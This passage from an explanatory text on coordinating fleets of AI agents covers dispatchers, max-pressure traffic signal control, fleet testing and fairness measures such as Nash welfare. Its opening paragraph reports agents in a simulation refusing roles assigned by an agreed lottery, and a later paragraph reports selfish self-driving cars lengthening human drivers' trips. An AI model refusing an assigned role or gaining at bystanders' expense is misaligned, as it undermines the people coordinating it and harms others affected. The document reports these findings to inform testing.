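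Agents must also accept their roles. In another Avalon-M1 test, a crew of eight was running out of air, and two had to leave for the other six to survive. The crew could draw lots to decide who left, but the result was not binding. Enough agents left in all 270 runs up to training step 190. At step 200, drawing lots failed in two of 30 runs, when most of the agents drawn refused to go and nobody replaced them.

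A dispatcher can adjust to whichever agents are present, but it needs current information from all of them. When agents have to coordinate by discussion, the time it takes depends on who talks to whom. In a simple model by Zarov and colleagues, each line of communication takes a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to one another, each spends c(n − 1) of its time communicating. If they communicate only through a chain of managers, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which is always below 2c. The Avalon-M1 teams were closer to the second pattern, but coordination still grew from 12 per cent of working time with one specialist to 30 per cent with eight.

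The dispatcher is also a single point of failure. If it fails, the fleet can limit the delay by switching to a suitable random policy. Each charger robot would then lose about three minutes, compared with ten if they all reverted to the solo policy.

### Traffic signals that compare neighbouring queues

Some fleets can coordinate without a dispatcher because each agent needs only information from its neighbours. In max-pressure control, each traffic signal compares the queue waiting to enter a road with the queues already on that road. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1992 method for radio networks. Engineers adapted it to traffic two decades later.

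Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go north, where 18 cars are already queued on the next road, and 12 are waiting to go east, where two are queued. If both directions can move cars equally fast, the northbound pressure is 20 − 18 = 2 and the eastbound pressure is 12 − 2 = 10. The signal gives the eastbound cars the green light, although their queue is shorter, because sending cars north would mostly move the jam to the next junction. In general, the signal multiplies each difference by the rate at which cars can move and adds up the results for all movements that share a green light. Where cars turn different ways at the next junction, it weights each queue there by the share of cars that join it.

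This local rule has a proven effect on the whole network:

1. Measure congestion by adding up the squares of all the queue lengths.
2. Moving one car from a queue of a cars to a queue of b changes this sum by −2(a − b) + 2. In the example, moving a car north reduces it by 2 and moving one east reduces it by 18. Choosing the highest pressure therefore gives roughly the largest reduction available.
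3. If demand is below the network's capacity, some signal plan could serve every queue slightly faster than it fills. Max-pressure control reduces the sum at least as well, apart from a fixed error.
4. When queues are long, the reduction outweighs the fixed error and the random arrival of new cars. The sum then falls on average, so the queues can't keep growing forever.

The signals achieve this without advance information about demand. An early version of the theorem, in *Distributed Traffic Signal Control for Maximum Network Throughput* (2012), requires that the network could handle slightly more demand than it receives. The standard proof also assumes that roads have unlimited room for queues, that each turning movement has its own queue, and that a known average share of drivers turns each way regardless of the signals. It leaves out the time cars need to travel between junctions.

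Real roads have limited room, so a queue can grow until it blocks the junction behind it. Al Asif and colleagues describe a later version that keeps the guarantee despite this limit inside the network, provided that queues at the edge can grow without limit. If demand exceeds capacity, no signal rule can keep the queues from growing, and the city has to hold cars back before they enter the crowded area.

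The guarantee is also only that the average queue stays finite, with no set limit on how long drivers wait. In one field trial, a version based on travel times reduced travel times by 4 per cent compared with well-tuned fixed timings. The method suits traffic signals because moving a car changes only two neighbouring queues. A trading agent's sale can affect every other trader through the price, so exchanging information with a few neighbours would not be enough.

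### Testing the whole fleet

A developer should test a policy at several levels of adoption, as well as on one agent and the full fleet, because partial adoption may work best. In a simulation of 33 junctions, Al Asif and colleagues report that a form of max-pressure control reduced total travel time by 8.2 per cent when installed everywhere, 10.4 per cent when installed at eight well-chosen junctions, and 11.4 per cent when installed at 20. The developer should also test on both sides of any point where capacity runs out, such as the 58 cars at which the invented robotaxi fleet began to build up a backlog in a blackout.

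The test should include shocks that reach many agents at once, such as a power cut, a false news report, an outdated status message or the loss of a central server. It helps to run each shock twice, once hitting the agents at different times and once hitting them all together. If only the second run causes trouble, the problem is that the agents act or need help at the same time.

Average performance is not a sufficient measure, because gains for some people can hide losses for others. When selfish self-driving cars replaced 40 per cent of human drivers in Ingolstadt, the average trip became 0.50 per cent shorter, but trips for the remaining human drivers became 1.66 per cent longer. The developer should report results separately for the fleet and for everyone else, along with the worst individual results, the longest queue and the time needed to recover. Measuring the correlation between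 agents' choices is also useful, because it can reveal a risk of crowding before the fleet is large enough to do damage.

Mohamed and colleagues found a more extreme case in a game called Clean Up, in which five agents earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Among the main methods they compared, the group with the highest total harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent got none, and two agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Another group harvested about 12 per cent less, but its poorest agent got 251 apples.

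To capture this difference, the researchers used Nash welfare, which is roughly the geometric mean of the agents' returns and falls sharply if any agent gets almost nothing. The first group scored 70 and the second scored 270. Nash welfare can also be misleading. In a game about preserving a shared stock of apples, agents that ignored one another had the highest Nash welfare, even though other groups harvested more. Mohamed and colleagues therefore report it with the total and the lowest individual return.

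Rules for single vehicles address only part of the problem. A developer could check one car against China's draft standard, but the proof of earthquake readiness that Koopman proposed would have to cover hundreds of cars at once.
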